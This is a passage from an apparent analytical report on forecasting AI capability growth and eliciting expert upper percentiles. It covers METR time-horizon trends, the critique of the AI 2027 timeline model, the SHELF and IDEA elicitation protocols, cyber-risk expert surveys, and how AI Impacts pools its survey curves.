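After one year, σ is 1.07 doublings. The 95th percentile is 281 hours, which is 1.645 × 1.07 = 1.76 doublings above the median, or 3.4 times the median. Adding up the 95th percentiles of the three parts instead would give about 650 hours. That is the 99.7th percentile of the same forecast, because the three parts are unlikely to all be extreme at once.

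| Forecast period | Median | 95th percentile | Share of variance from the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19 hours | 45 hours | 7% |
| 1 year | 83 hours | 281 hours | 56% |
| 2 years | 571 hours | 4,200 hours | 83% |

Better measurement of current models narrows the range most for a forecast of a few months, but it hardly helps over two years, when most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate.

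Assuming that the errors in level and growth rate are independent probably makes the upper estimates too low. If METR has overestimated the newest models, it has also overestimated recent growth, since those models are at the end of the fitted line. A correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the one-year 95th percentile from 281 to about 344 hours. The starting point is biased upward, because Opus 4.6 held the record when METR measured it, and record holders tend to have had some luck. Starting from 8.3 hours, the geometric mean of the two February models, would lower every figure in the table by about 30%.

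The assumed shape of growth affects projections little at first and far more later. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 12-hour horizon reaches 103 hours after one year, compared with 83 under exponential growth. After two years it reaches about 2,550 hours compared with 571, and after three years 1.7 million compared with 3,900.

### Four curves through the same data

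In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss examined how far METR's results determine the shape of growth. Moss used the Bayesian item-response model described earlier, in which every AI model has an ability score, and let the typical ability follow four paths over time. With a linear path, the horizon grows exponentially, and with a quadratic path, growth accelerates. A power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating path levels off.

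The table shows when each path reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years of human time, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| Path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
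| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Higher capability means earlier dates here, so the upper tail is the early end of each interval. A forecaster who trusts the linear path would give a 2.5% chance to a 125-year horizon before June 2031. Under the quadratic path, the average date for that horizon is a year and a half before June 2031. Each interval covers uncertainty within one path but not uncertainty about which path is right. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

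Moss compared the paths with a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a fitted model predicts results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.067 for every path.

The small differences are expected given the structure of the statistical model. When the analyst leaves out one result, the AI model's other results still indicate its ability, so the prediction hardly depends on the path. The statistical model also lets each AI model lie above or below the path, which absorbs most of the remaining misfit. A more relevant test would leave out all the newest AI models and predict their results from the older ones, but it could only check forecasts about as far ahead as the period left out, so it would provide little evidence about forecasts for 2030.

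The same kind of score can separate hypotheses clearly when the data bear on the difference between them. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, tested Moss's suggestion that a Weibull curve might describe people's completion times better than a lognormal. Korenblit fitted three families to the individual timed attempts and got scores of −1,097.5 for a Student-t curve on the logarithm of the times, −1,164.9 for the lognormal and −1,219.3 for the Weibull, where higher is better. The times have a heavy right tail even on the log scale, where a Weibull curve always has its longer tail on the left. The attempts show the shape of the distribution directly, whereas the growth paths differ mainly in years that have not happened yet.

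The shape of the trend remains unclear even when older data are included. Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that a linear path or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the full record, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. When Moss refitted all four paths to METR's old and new results together, their scores differed by at most about 3 points. The longer record also has a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth path fits well.

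METR fits an exponential trend, which it found fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in data from the early part of such a curve can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This instability is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the trend, but it isn't evidence against one.

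Nguyen and Fithian warn that task difficulty may not keep rising evenly with human completion time beyond 30 hours. If it doesn't, the time-horizon trend could bend even if AI ability improves steadily. AI progress would appear to speed up suddenly if difficulty rose little over that range, and to stall if it rose steeply.

### Weighting several curves

If the data are not enough to choose a curve, a forecaster can give each curve a weight and combine them into one distribution. Moss gives an example in which the quadratic path and the power law have equal weight and the target is an 80% success rate on a randomly chosen 125-year task. The average date for reaching that target is about April 2031, the midpoint of the two paths' averages.

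Unlike averages, percentiles do not combine this simply. Suppose a fast curve has weight w and lies so far above a slow one that they hardly overlap. The combined 95th percentile is then the fast curve's percentile at 1 − 0.05/w. With a weight of 40% it is the fast curve's 87.5th percentile, and with 10% it is the fast curve's median. Below 5%, it lies within the slow curve's range. A forecaster who raises the weight from 4% to 10% can therefore greatly increase the 95th percentile while barely changing the median.

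When the curves overlap, the change is more gradual. Take the two-year example above, with medians of 571 hours for exponential growth and 2,550 hours for the curve with shrinking doubling times, and assume the same spread of 1.75 doublings around each. The combined 95th percentile is then:

- 4,200 hours with no weight on the faster curve
- 5,800 hours with a weight of 10%
- 12,600 hours with a weight of 50%
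- 18,800 hours with all the weight on it

A weight of 10% raises the median by 13% and the 95th percentile by 38%. The true effect would be larger, because errors in the initial growth rate matter more when growth accelerates.

The weights are judgements, and readers can dispute them only if the forecaster publishes them. If the forecaster also publishes the percentile under each curve, readers can calculate an estimate with their own weights.

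### The AI 2027 timeline model

The best-documented dispute over the shape of growth concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost. One version of the model extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to a threshold, which Lifland set at 10 years of human time and Jurkovic at 1.5 months.

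The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. They started the curve at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist writing under that pseudonym worked out what the curve implies. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α the reduction, here 0.1, the horizon after time t is

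H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6), so the horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into this finite time because each is shorter than the last by a constant factor.

T₀/α does not depend on the starting horizon H₀. titotal noted that the curve could start at a nanosecond and still pass a trillion years before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting value in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and the most likely date stayed in 2026. Under purely exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time, that change would have added 36 doublings, or more than 13 years. One of the model's authors replied that they would have given rapid superexponential growth a much lower probability if the starting horizon had been lower.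 That is sensible, but the code did not make this probability depend on the starting horizon.

The original model also treated the 10% reduction and the 15-minute starting point as exact. It sampled the first doubling time from a lognormal distribution, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months, so the date of the infinite horizon ranged from about two to seven and a half years after the start. Even the exponential option grew faster than exponentially, because the model separately assumed that AI tools would speed up AI research. When titotal applied that assumption to earlier years, it implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

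The published arguments for the superexponential curve were mostly qualitative. The forecasters thought that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. They also suggested that a system better than any human should eventually be able to do tasks of any length, though they were unsure whether METR's definition allows an infinite horizon. titotal doubted that the argument about skill applies to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from.

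If companies now release models sooner after finishing them, as the forecasters wrote, then growth measured from release dates overstates the true rate. The forecasters had also mistakenly counted this trend in favour of faster growth. Suppose the delay shrank from seven months to one over two years of releases. The models would then have been finished over 30 months, not 24, so the true doubling time would be 25% longer than the one measured from release dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

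To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's results. Both matched the record closely, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six defensible curves, which reached Lifland's threshold anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. Two of the six, including the one built from Jurkovic's median parameters, put the 80% horizon at 1.5 months by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, so reaching 1.5 months by mid-2026 required a roughly 200-fold rise in under half a year.

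Lifland replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors. He offered titotal $500 for finding the errors but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. By then he had released a revised model that treated the 10% reduction as uncertain and allowed superexponential growth to begin later. Its two versions had median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one arriving by the end of 2027.

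In a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project disagreed with most of the criticisms but acknowledged "a few outright errors". With Lifland's parameters, the median of the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after fixes for the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. The group's defence is that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

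Corrections to the model shifted its median by 27 months, although the input data had not changed. That shift is large compared with most of the statistical intervals in this field. The early tail moved less, and dates in 2027 kept a substantial probability. The combined forecast gets nearly all its early dates from the superexponential curve, so the probability assigned to that curve determines the early tail, and the corrections left much of that probability in place. A modeller who had tried the code before the critique appeared, and who later wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had set that probability to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

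The project has since changed its target to an "automated coder", for which Moss used a horizon of 125 years. The forecasters have not yet settled what shape growth will take. Lifland's interview on the podcast AXRP, *50* (2026), covered when time horizons become infinite, among other topics.

### Filling in horizons from other benchmarks

METR often measures a model weeks after its release or not at all, so a trend fitted to its measurements can miss the newest models. In February 2026 one forecaster tried to predict METR's results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from other benchmarks. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one ability score per model. The forecaster then converted ability into a time horizon using a regression on eight models that METR had measured.

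In a poll, the forecaster's Twitter followers had given average estimates of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The regression gave a similar estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex but a much higher one for Opus 4.6, mainly because of Opus 4.6's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The forecaster distrusted this result, since developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

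Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, and adding them changed the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 now looked easier and the coding test SWE-Bench Pro looked harder, so GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with an estimated 11 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 5.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which matches the order estimated before the new scores were added.

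Because the regression includes only eight models and each new model has only a handful of scores, a single release can reorder the estimates. A forecaster can test for this in advance by refitting the regression with each model left out in turn. If the estimates move by a factor of two, the estimate of the present level needs a wider error margin than METR's factor of two.

Projections from benchmarks near their ceiling are even less reliable. Another analyst converted scores on SWE-bench Verified into horizons and found that an increase from Opus 4.6's 80.8% to a newer model's 93.9% raised the implied 50% horizon from 6 to 34 hours. The analyst didn't publish the method at the time because nobody knows what score a perfect system would get on the benchmark, and without that number the implied horizon could be almost anything.

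### METR's forward bounds

Evaluators rarely publish a numerical upper percentile for future models. METR did so when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, giving a 97.5th-percentile projection of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. Reaching that from the model's measured 2 hours 42 minutes would take 2.3 doublings in about five months, or one every 65 days. Reaching it from the upper end of the model's confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, would take only 1.2 doublings, or one every 125 days. The bound therefore allowed for either much faster growth than METR had seen or a measurement that was too low by a factor of two, but not both.

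The calculation in the 12-hour example gives a similar figure. With METR's interval for the starting level, a doubling time of 131 days and the same uncertainty about the rate, the median after 150 days is 6 hours and the 97.5th percentile is 14.5 hours. Including variation between individual models raises that percentile to 18 hours, just under the 20 hours that METR still considered too low for catastrophic risk.

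METR later measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December, at about 5.9 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex at about 5.8 hours. Both are close to that median and less than half the bound. A 97.5% bound should hold 39 times out of 40, so its holding once is weak evidence that METR set it correctly.

The projection covered only OpenAI's models, and its bound of 13 hours 25 minutes would have failed within six months as a limit for the whole industry. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the bound in February, and on May 8 METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".

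An upper bound for the whole industry has to account for the best of several developers' models. If five models a year scatter around a common trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the best of them is on average 0.58 doublings above the trend, a factor of 1.5. A trend fitted only to record-setting models already includes this difference, so adding it again would double-count it.

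## How to ask experts for high percentiles

METR's longest task takes a person about 30 hours, and no benchmark directly measures how much an AI system would help a criminal. Analysts who need an upper percentile for such quantities often ask experts, whose answers depend partly on the wording of the question.

### Fixing the probability or fixing the value

An analyst can fix a probability and ask for the matching value, for example "What 50% time horizon are you 95% sure this model does not exceed?" *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) describes early experiments in which Alpert and Raiffa used this method, called direct fractile assessment (a fractile is a percentile). The analyst can also fix a value and ask for the probability of exceeding it, for example "What is the chance that this model's 50% time horizon is above 100 hours?"

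An expert who puts the 95th percentile at 100 hours should also give a 5% chance of exceeding 100 hours. Real experts rarely have a complete distribution in mind, so one might put that chance at 12% instead. Suppose this expert's median is 20 hours and the analyst fits a lognormal curve. The first answer gives a 99th percentile of about 195 hours. The second gives a 95th percentile of 190 hours and a 99th of 484.

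Experiments suggest that asking for the probability of a fixed value tends to produce wider distributions than asking for the value at a fixed percentile. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) summarises earlier work in which people produced 90% intervals that were much too narrow. When other people judged those same intervals, they gave them less than a 90% chance of containing the truth. However, an expert may take the 100 hours in the question as a hint about what the analyst considers realistic.

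The ADINA procedure uses this difference. The analyst proposes an interval, asks for its probability, and widens or narrows it until the stated probability reaches the target. The resulting intervals were less overconfident, but people went back to narrow ones as soon as they had to produce intervals directly. A simpler way to use the difference is to ask the expert both questions, point out any contradiction, such as between "100 hours" and "12%", and have them decide which answer to change.

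### Why stated percentiles tend to be too low

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as half the time. At that rate, if the misses fall evenly on both sides, a quarter of the true values lie above the interval, and people's stated 95th percentile is really about their 75th. Psychologists call this form of overconfidence overprecision.

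Expertise does not remove overconfidence. In one experiment, information technology professionals and university students gave 90% intervals for facts about the IT industry and about the university. The two groups were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it.

Soll and colleagues ran three experiments on quantities such as commuting times, house prices and temperatures to find out why people's forecasts are too narrow. A forecast of a random commuter's travel time should allow for both the variation among commuters and the forecaster's limited knowledge of how commuting times are distributed. People roughly matched the variation. They also knew that their knowledge was limited, but did not spread their probabilities widely enough to reflect it. Alpert and Raiffa had already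 urged their own subjects, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"

A distribution can be wider than reality and still be overconfident. To explain their measure, Soll and colleagues use an invented judge of finishing times in the 2016 Boston Marathon. The judge spreads probability fairly evenly and gives the largest share, 38%, to times between five and six hours, but 58% of the runners took between three and four hours. The same can happen with forecasts of time horizons. An expert may have a good sense of how much AI models released in the same month differ, but allow too little for being wrong about the trend. Asking separately about the trend and the differences between models would at least make the expert put a number on each.

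Another remedy is to ask about the two ends of the interval separately. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared asking for an 80% interval in one question with asking two questions, one for a value the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and one for a value it had a 90% chance of staying below. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) recounts that people were less overconfident with two questions. Soll and Klayman thought that each question prompted a new search of memory, which brought up more evidence. In one experiment, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time with one question and 57% with two.

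Asking for each percentile separately doesn't always work better than asking for an interval. Haran and colleagues asked 103 Pittsburgh residents for the city's high temperature one month ahead, both as a 90% interval and as separate 5th and 95th percentiles. With both formats, the intervals contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. The separate questions produced wider intervals on average, but this was partly because eight people gave very extreme values, and extra width from a few people does little for the group's hit rate.

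### Probabilities for a full set of ranges

The main purpose of the Pittsburgh experiment was to test a third format, in which people see the whole scale divided into ranges and assign each range a probability, with the probabilities required to total 100%. The researchers worked out the 90% interval these probabilities implied. They repeated the comparison with other people and questions. The table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the true value.

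| Question | Participants | Interval stated directly | Interval from ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington temperature | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| First election years of US presidents | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The ranges did better every time, but came close to 90% only in Pittsburgh. The two temperature experiments are weaker tests than their sample sizes suggest. Everyone in Pittsburgh was forecasting days with highs between 67°F and 73°F, so a month of unusual weather would have changed most of the hits together. The presidents experiment varied the true answers, so it is the best evidence of the three.

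In the Washington experiment, the researchers varied the ranges on the form. People who saw 20 ranges instead of 10 put some probability in more of them (6.4 on average, against 4.2), but not in enough of them to make up for each range being smaller, so their intervals were narrower. The analyst's choice of ranges therefore affects the answer. Hit rates did not differ significantly, though the effect of the number of ranges came close (p = 0.08).

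In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that the form was also responsible for some of the improvement. People who see a row of empty boxes may feel they should put something in each one, even for ranges they think impossible. They ran ten preregistered studies in which participants made a best guess about sports results or other people's preferences. Some participants also filled in probabilities for the ranges, and all of them then rated their confidence in the guess.

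Assigning probabilities to ranges usually made people more confident in their guesses. In a study with 1,816 participants, those who did so put the chance that their guess was nearly right four to five percentage points higher than those who gave only a guess, but their guesses were no more accurate. Most had put the bulk of their probability near their guess, and seeing this seems to have reassured them. In two later studies, participants ticked the ranges they considered possible before assigning probabilities, and 62% and 65% of them then gave some probability to a range they had not ticked.

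Hu and Simmons replicated the wider intervals in most of the studies where they checked. They could not replicate another result from the presidents experiment, that people who had practised with ranges later gave wider direct intervals (20.8 years against 15.6). Practice with ranges may therefore not teach people to give better percentiles in other formats. All the participants were online volunteers without special expertise, so the studies don't show how AI researchers would respond.

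For upper-tail estimates, a question format should be judged by how often the truth exceeds the stated percentile. By that measure, asking experts to assign probabilities to ranges still works better than asking for the percentile directly. But a few points of probability that an expert adds out of politeness can determine the estimate. Suppose the top range on a form is "above 1,000 hours". If an expert puts 4% there, the 95th percentile is below 1,000 hours. If the expert puts 6% there, it is above 1,000 hours, and the form does not record how far above. The analyst can ask whether the 6% was deliberate and what would have to be true for the value to exceed 1,000 hours.

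### The steps of SHELF and IDEA

Formal protocols combine several of these remedies. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed one such protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which uses a workshop with a trained facilitator.

1. The facilitator defines the quantity exactly, circulates a summary of the evidence, and trains the experts on practice questions.
2. Each expert privately writes down plausible limits, the lowest and highest values that they would consider credible.
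3. Each expert then privately gives a median and, in one common version, the two quartiles.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group, which discusses why they differ.
5. The group agrees on the judgements that a rational, impartial observer would make after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator fits a curve to the agreed judgements, reads off values that nobody stated, such as the 95th percentile, and asks whether the group accepts them. If not, the group revises its judgements.

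Experts give their plausible limits before the median because people who start with a central estimate tend to stay close to it. The quartiles describe the middle of the distribution, so the tail of the final curve is mostly extrapolated from them. With a median of 20 hours and an upper quartile of 40, a lognormal curve has a 95th percentile of 108 hours. Raising the quartile to 55 raises the 95th percentile to 236. Few experts could say why they prefer 55 to 40, but many would have a view on whether 236 hours is believable, and the last step lets them use that view. If the group had earlier put its upper plausible limit at 150 hours, it would have to change either that limit or the quartile of 55.

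The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) can run entirely online. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how one group applies it to AI. Each expert studies the material and makes private estimates with written reasons. The organisers collate the estimates and lead a discussion of where the experts disagree most. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and unlike SHELF, the protocol does not ask the experts to agree.

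In the IDEA protocol, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity, then states how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes results from a test of this four-step question. The 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points. The researchers called this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but question difficulty varies between studies, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

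When experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence rating for that range, the tail depends heavily on the confidence rating. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 hours and the highest plausible value is 100. If the expert is 80% confident in the range and the remaining probability is split evenly above and below it, 100 hours is the 90th percentile. If the expert is 60% confident, it is only the 80th. A lognormal curve with a median of 20 hours then has a 95th percentile of 158 hours in the first case and about 465 in the second. Organisers who discuss only the best guesses and limits therefore overlook the confidence rating, which roughly triples the 95th percentile in this example.

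### Which percentile to ask for

An analyst who needs a 99th percentile could ask experts for it directly, but few people have practice telling a 1-in-100 event from a 1-in-20 one. A 90th percentile is easier to judge because people can imagine ten similar cases, one of which goes higher, but the analyst then has to assume a distribution family to extrapolate to the 99th.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave a median of 20 hours and a 90th percentile of 100, and the choice of family changed the 99th percentile by a factor of 2.3. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs follow the lognormal curve and the analyst asks for the 99th percentile directly. If the forecaster confuses 1 in 100 with 1 in 20, the answer will be 158 hours instead of 371, which is also too low by a factor of 2.3. The direct question is then no more accurate at the 99th percentile, and it makes the estimate of the 95th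 worse, because a lognormal curve through the median and the mistaken answer puts the 95th at 86 hours instead of 158. If the forecaster confuses 1 in 100 with 1 in 50, the answer is 264 hours, which is too low by a factor of 1.4, and the direct question is the better choice.

The 95th percentile is a reasonable compromise. If an expert gives 158 hours for it, the three distribution families put the 99th percentile between about 290 and 503 hours, a factor of 1.7. If the danger threshold is a fixed value, such as 500 hours, an analyst can also ask for the chance that the horizon exceeds it. In this example, the families put that chance between 1 in 870 and 1 in 99, so even a rough answer could rule out one of them. An expert who says "about 1%" has probably not distinguished 1 in 99 from 1 in 190, but has rejected 1 in 870.

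Experts cannot directly supply percentiles beyond the 99th. If the analyst needs them, the analyst can report what each distribution family implies and let the experts object, as in the last step of SHELF.

### How AI studies ask

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). In 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence in two steps. Panel members first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which this would happen, assuming that it does. The percentiles of that year are conditional, so a reader has to multiply them by the first answer to get overall chances. If an expert gives 80% to the first question and a 10% chance of arrival by 2032 to the second, the overall chance of arrival by 2032 is 8%.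 Early dates correspond to the upper tail of capabilities, and a reader who wants the year by which the overall chance reaches 10% needs this expert's 12.5th conditional percentile.

Instead of asking experts for a percentile, a survey can fix a value and ask for the probability of exceeding it. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of this kind, in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They gave one estimate for conditions at the time and others assuming that AI systems had certain abilities. The median specialist gave 0.3% for conditions at the time and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This method still requires people to tell one small probability from another,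 as estimating a 99th percentile does.

Cybersecurity studies have linked their questions to benchmark scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot on whether a criminal group that had already got into a large company's systems could create working malware. The researchers showed experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved these five in 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI system could solve. Of the twenty people invited, seven completed the survey, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question.

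The experts gave single probabilities without percentiles, so the intervals reflect disagreement among the experts, not each expert's own uncertainty. With an AI system able to solve the hardest tasks, the estimated chance of success was 40% to 65%. Much of that range came from a split between two discussion groups. One thought that solving such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought real malware work is too messy for puzzle-solving to matter much. Estimates within each group converged around its own argument, so the result depended partly on how the experts were grouped.

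The pilot had other framing problems. The researchers told everyone that the chance of success without AI was 25%. On the easiest task, first estimates ran from 25% to 75%, and after a five-minute discussion they all lay between 25.5% and 30%. The low estimates may be right for an easy task, but participants may also have anchored on the 25% baseline, and the pilot's design cannot separate the two explanations. Participants also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Randomizing the task order for each participant would have let the researchers measure this effect. The question also did not specify whether the AI system could solve the task once or every time, and some participants asked about this.

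*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a longer follow-up study that used the full IDEA question. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values and a confidence level in each of two rounds, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds. The ransomware scenario had ten factors, such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts a year and the chance that each step succeeds. With five benchmark tasks for each factor, an expert faced up to 50 questions, or 200 numbers, per round. To shorten the work, the researchers left out factors that were already at least 85% likely without AI.

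The experts' confidence in their own ranges varied widely. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed much more than their estimates of probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. The spread also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the experts agreed least about the most capable AI systems, and an upper-tail estimate of harm depends most on those answers. Nine experts are too few to show how opinion divides across the wider profession.

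Earlier research found that experts asked for a best guess tend to report the single most likely value, or mode. On a skewed distribution, the mode can be far from the median. The lognormal curve with a median of 20 hours and a 90th percentile of 100 has its mode at about 4 hours and its mean at 44. If an expert reports 4 hours and the analyst treats it as the median, the refitted curve has a 95th percentile of about 247 hours instead of 158. An analyst can prevent this by asking for the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below, as SHELF does.

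Recruiting experts is slow, and several groups have tried language models as substitutes. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions in the roles of five security specialists. Its probabilities were close to the experts', but it estimated lower quantities, and the gap in total risk widened as the tasks got harder. It also expressed less uncertainty than the experts, especially about highly capable AI. The simulated panel would therefore have given a lower tail estimate than the human panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares similar simulated five-member panels with the human experts in both cyber studies, which were published after the models' training data ended. A close match would show that the models can reproduce a panel's answers, including any overconfidence.

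Superforecasters are another possible substitute, since they have more practice with probabilities than most specialists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats as an open question whether they can usefully judge how much an AI ability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack.

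## Fitting and pooling the experts' answers

In an elicitation, each expert gives two or three percentiles. To get a 95th or 99th percentile for the whole panel, the analyst fits a curve to each expert's answers and then combines the curves. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, the choice of curve hardly changes the result, but the method of combining them changes it by years. In a panel of nine experts, both choices can matter.

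### From percentiles to a curve

A two-parameter curve can always fit two percentiles exactly, so testing the choice of family requires a third. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023 as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The table treats these as one person's answers. Each curve matches the 50% and 90% answers exactly, which leaves the 10% answer as a check.

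| Family | Years until a 10% chance | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | 5 | 10% | not asked |
| Weibull | 4.7 | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Gamma | 5.5 | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Lognormal | 8.0 | 2.6% | 0.06% |

On a lognormal curve, the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. Here the two ratios are 4 and 2.5, so the lognormal is a poor choice. The gamma and Weibull curves both come close to the first answer, but the probabilities they give to the first two years, the upper tail here, still differ by a factor of 1.6.

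An analyst fitting a two-parameter curve to three answers can also look for the best compromise among them. The AI Impacts researchers use the gamma curve with the smallest sum of squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that this method fits more than 15% of responses extremely poorly. In those cases the curve tends to match two answers well and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds by a factor of 777.

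The extreme misfits occur because squared error penalizes a miss from 90% to 99.98% about as much as a miss from 50% to 40%. Adamczewski instead recommends a logarithmic loss, which penalizes the first miss more than 25 times as heavily as the second and avoided these misfits.

A third approach drops the two-parameter family. Adamczewski used interpolated curves that pass through all three answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe a simpler rule that spreads probability evenly between an expert's stated percentiles on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. To bound the tails, the analyst takes the range covering every panel member's percentiles and extends it by 10%.

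The added tail can depend heavily on the other experts' answers. Suppose the panel's percentiles for a time horizon run from 2 to 300 hours, and one expert's 95th percentile is 158 hours. On the ordinary scale, the extended range ends at about 330 hours, which puts this expert's 99th percentile at about 295 hours. On the logarithmic scale, the expert's 99th percentile is 394 hours. If a colleague's 95th percentile raised the top of the panel's range from 300 to 1,000 hours, the first expert's 99th percentile on the ordinary scale would rise from 295 to 911 hours, even though that expert's answers were unchanged.

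### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts gives half its respondents three probabilities and asks for the matching years, and gives the other half three dates and asks for the matching probabilities. It fits a gamma curve to each person's answers and averages the curves at each date. With this method, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 50% date moved to 2042 in the next round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

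The survey also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, which should be nearly the same event. In the latest round, the 50% date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks. Adamczewski combined the two questions for the 2023 round, switched to the interpolated curves, and took the median of the respondents' curves instead of their mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
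|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, interpolated curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

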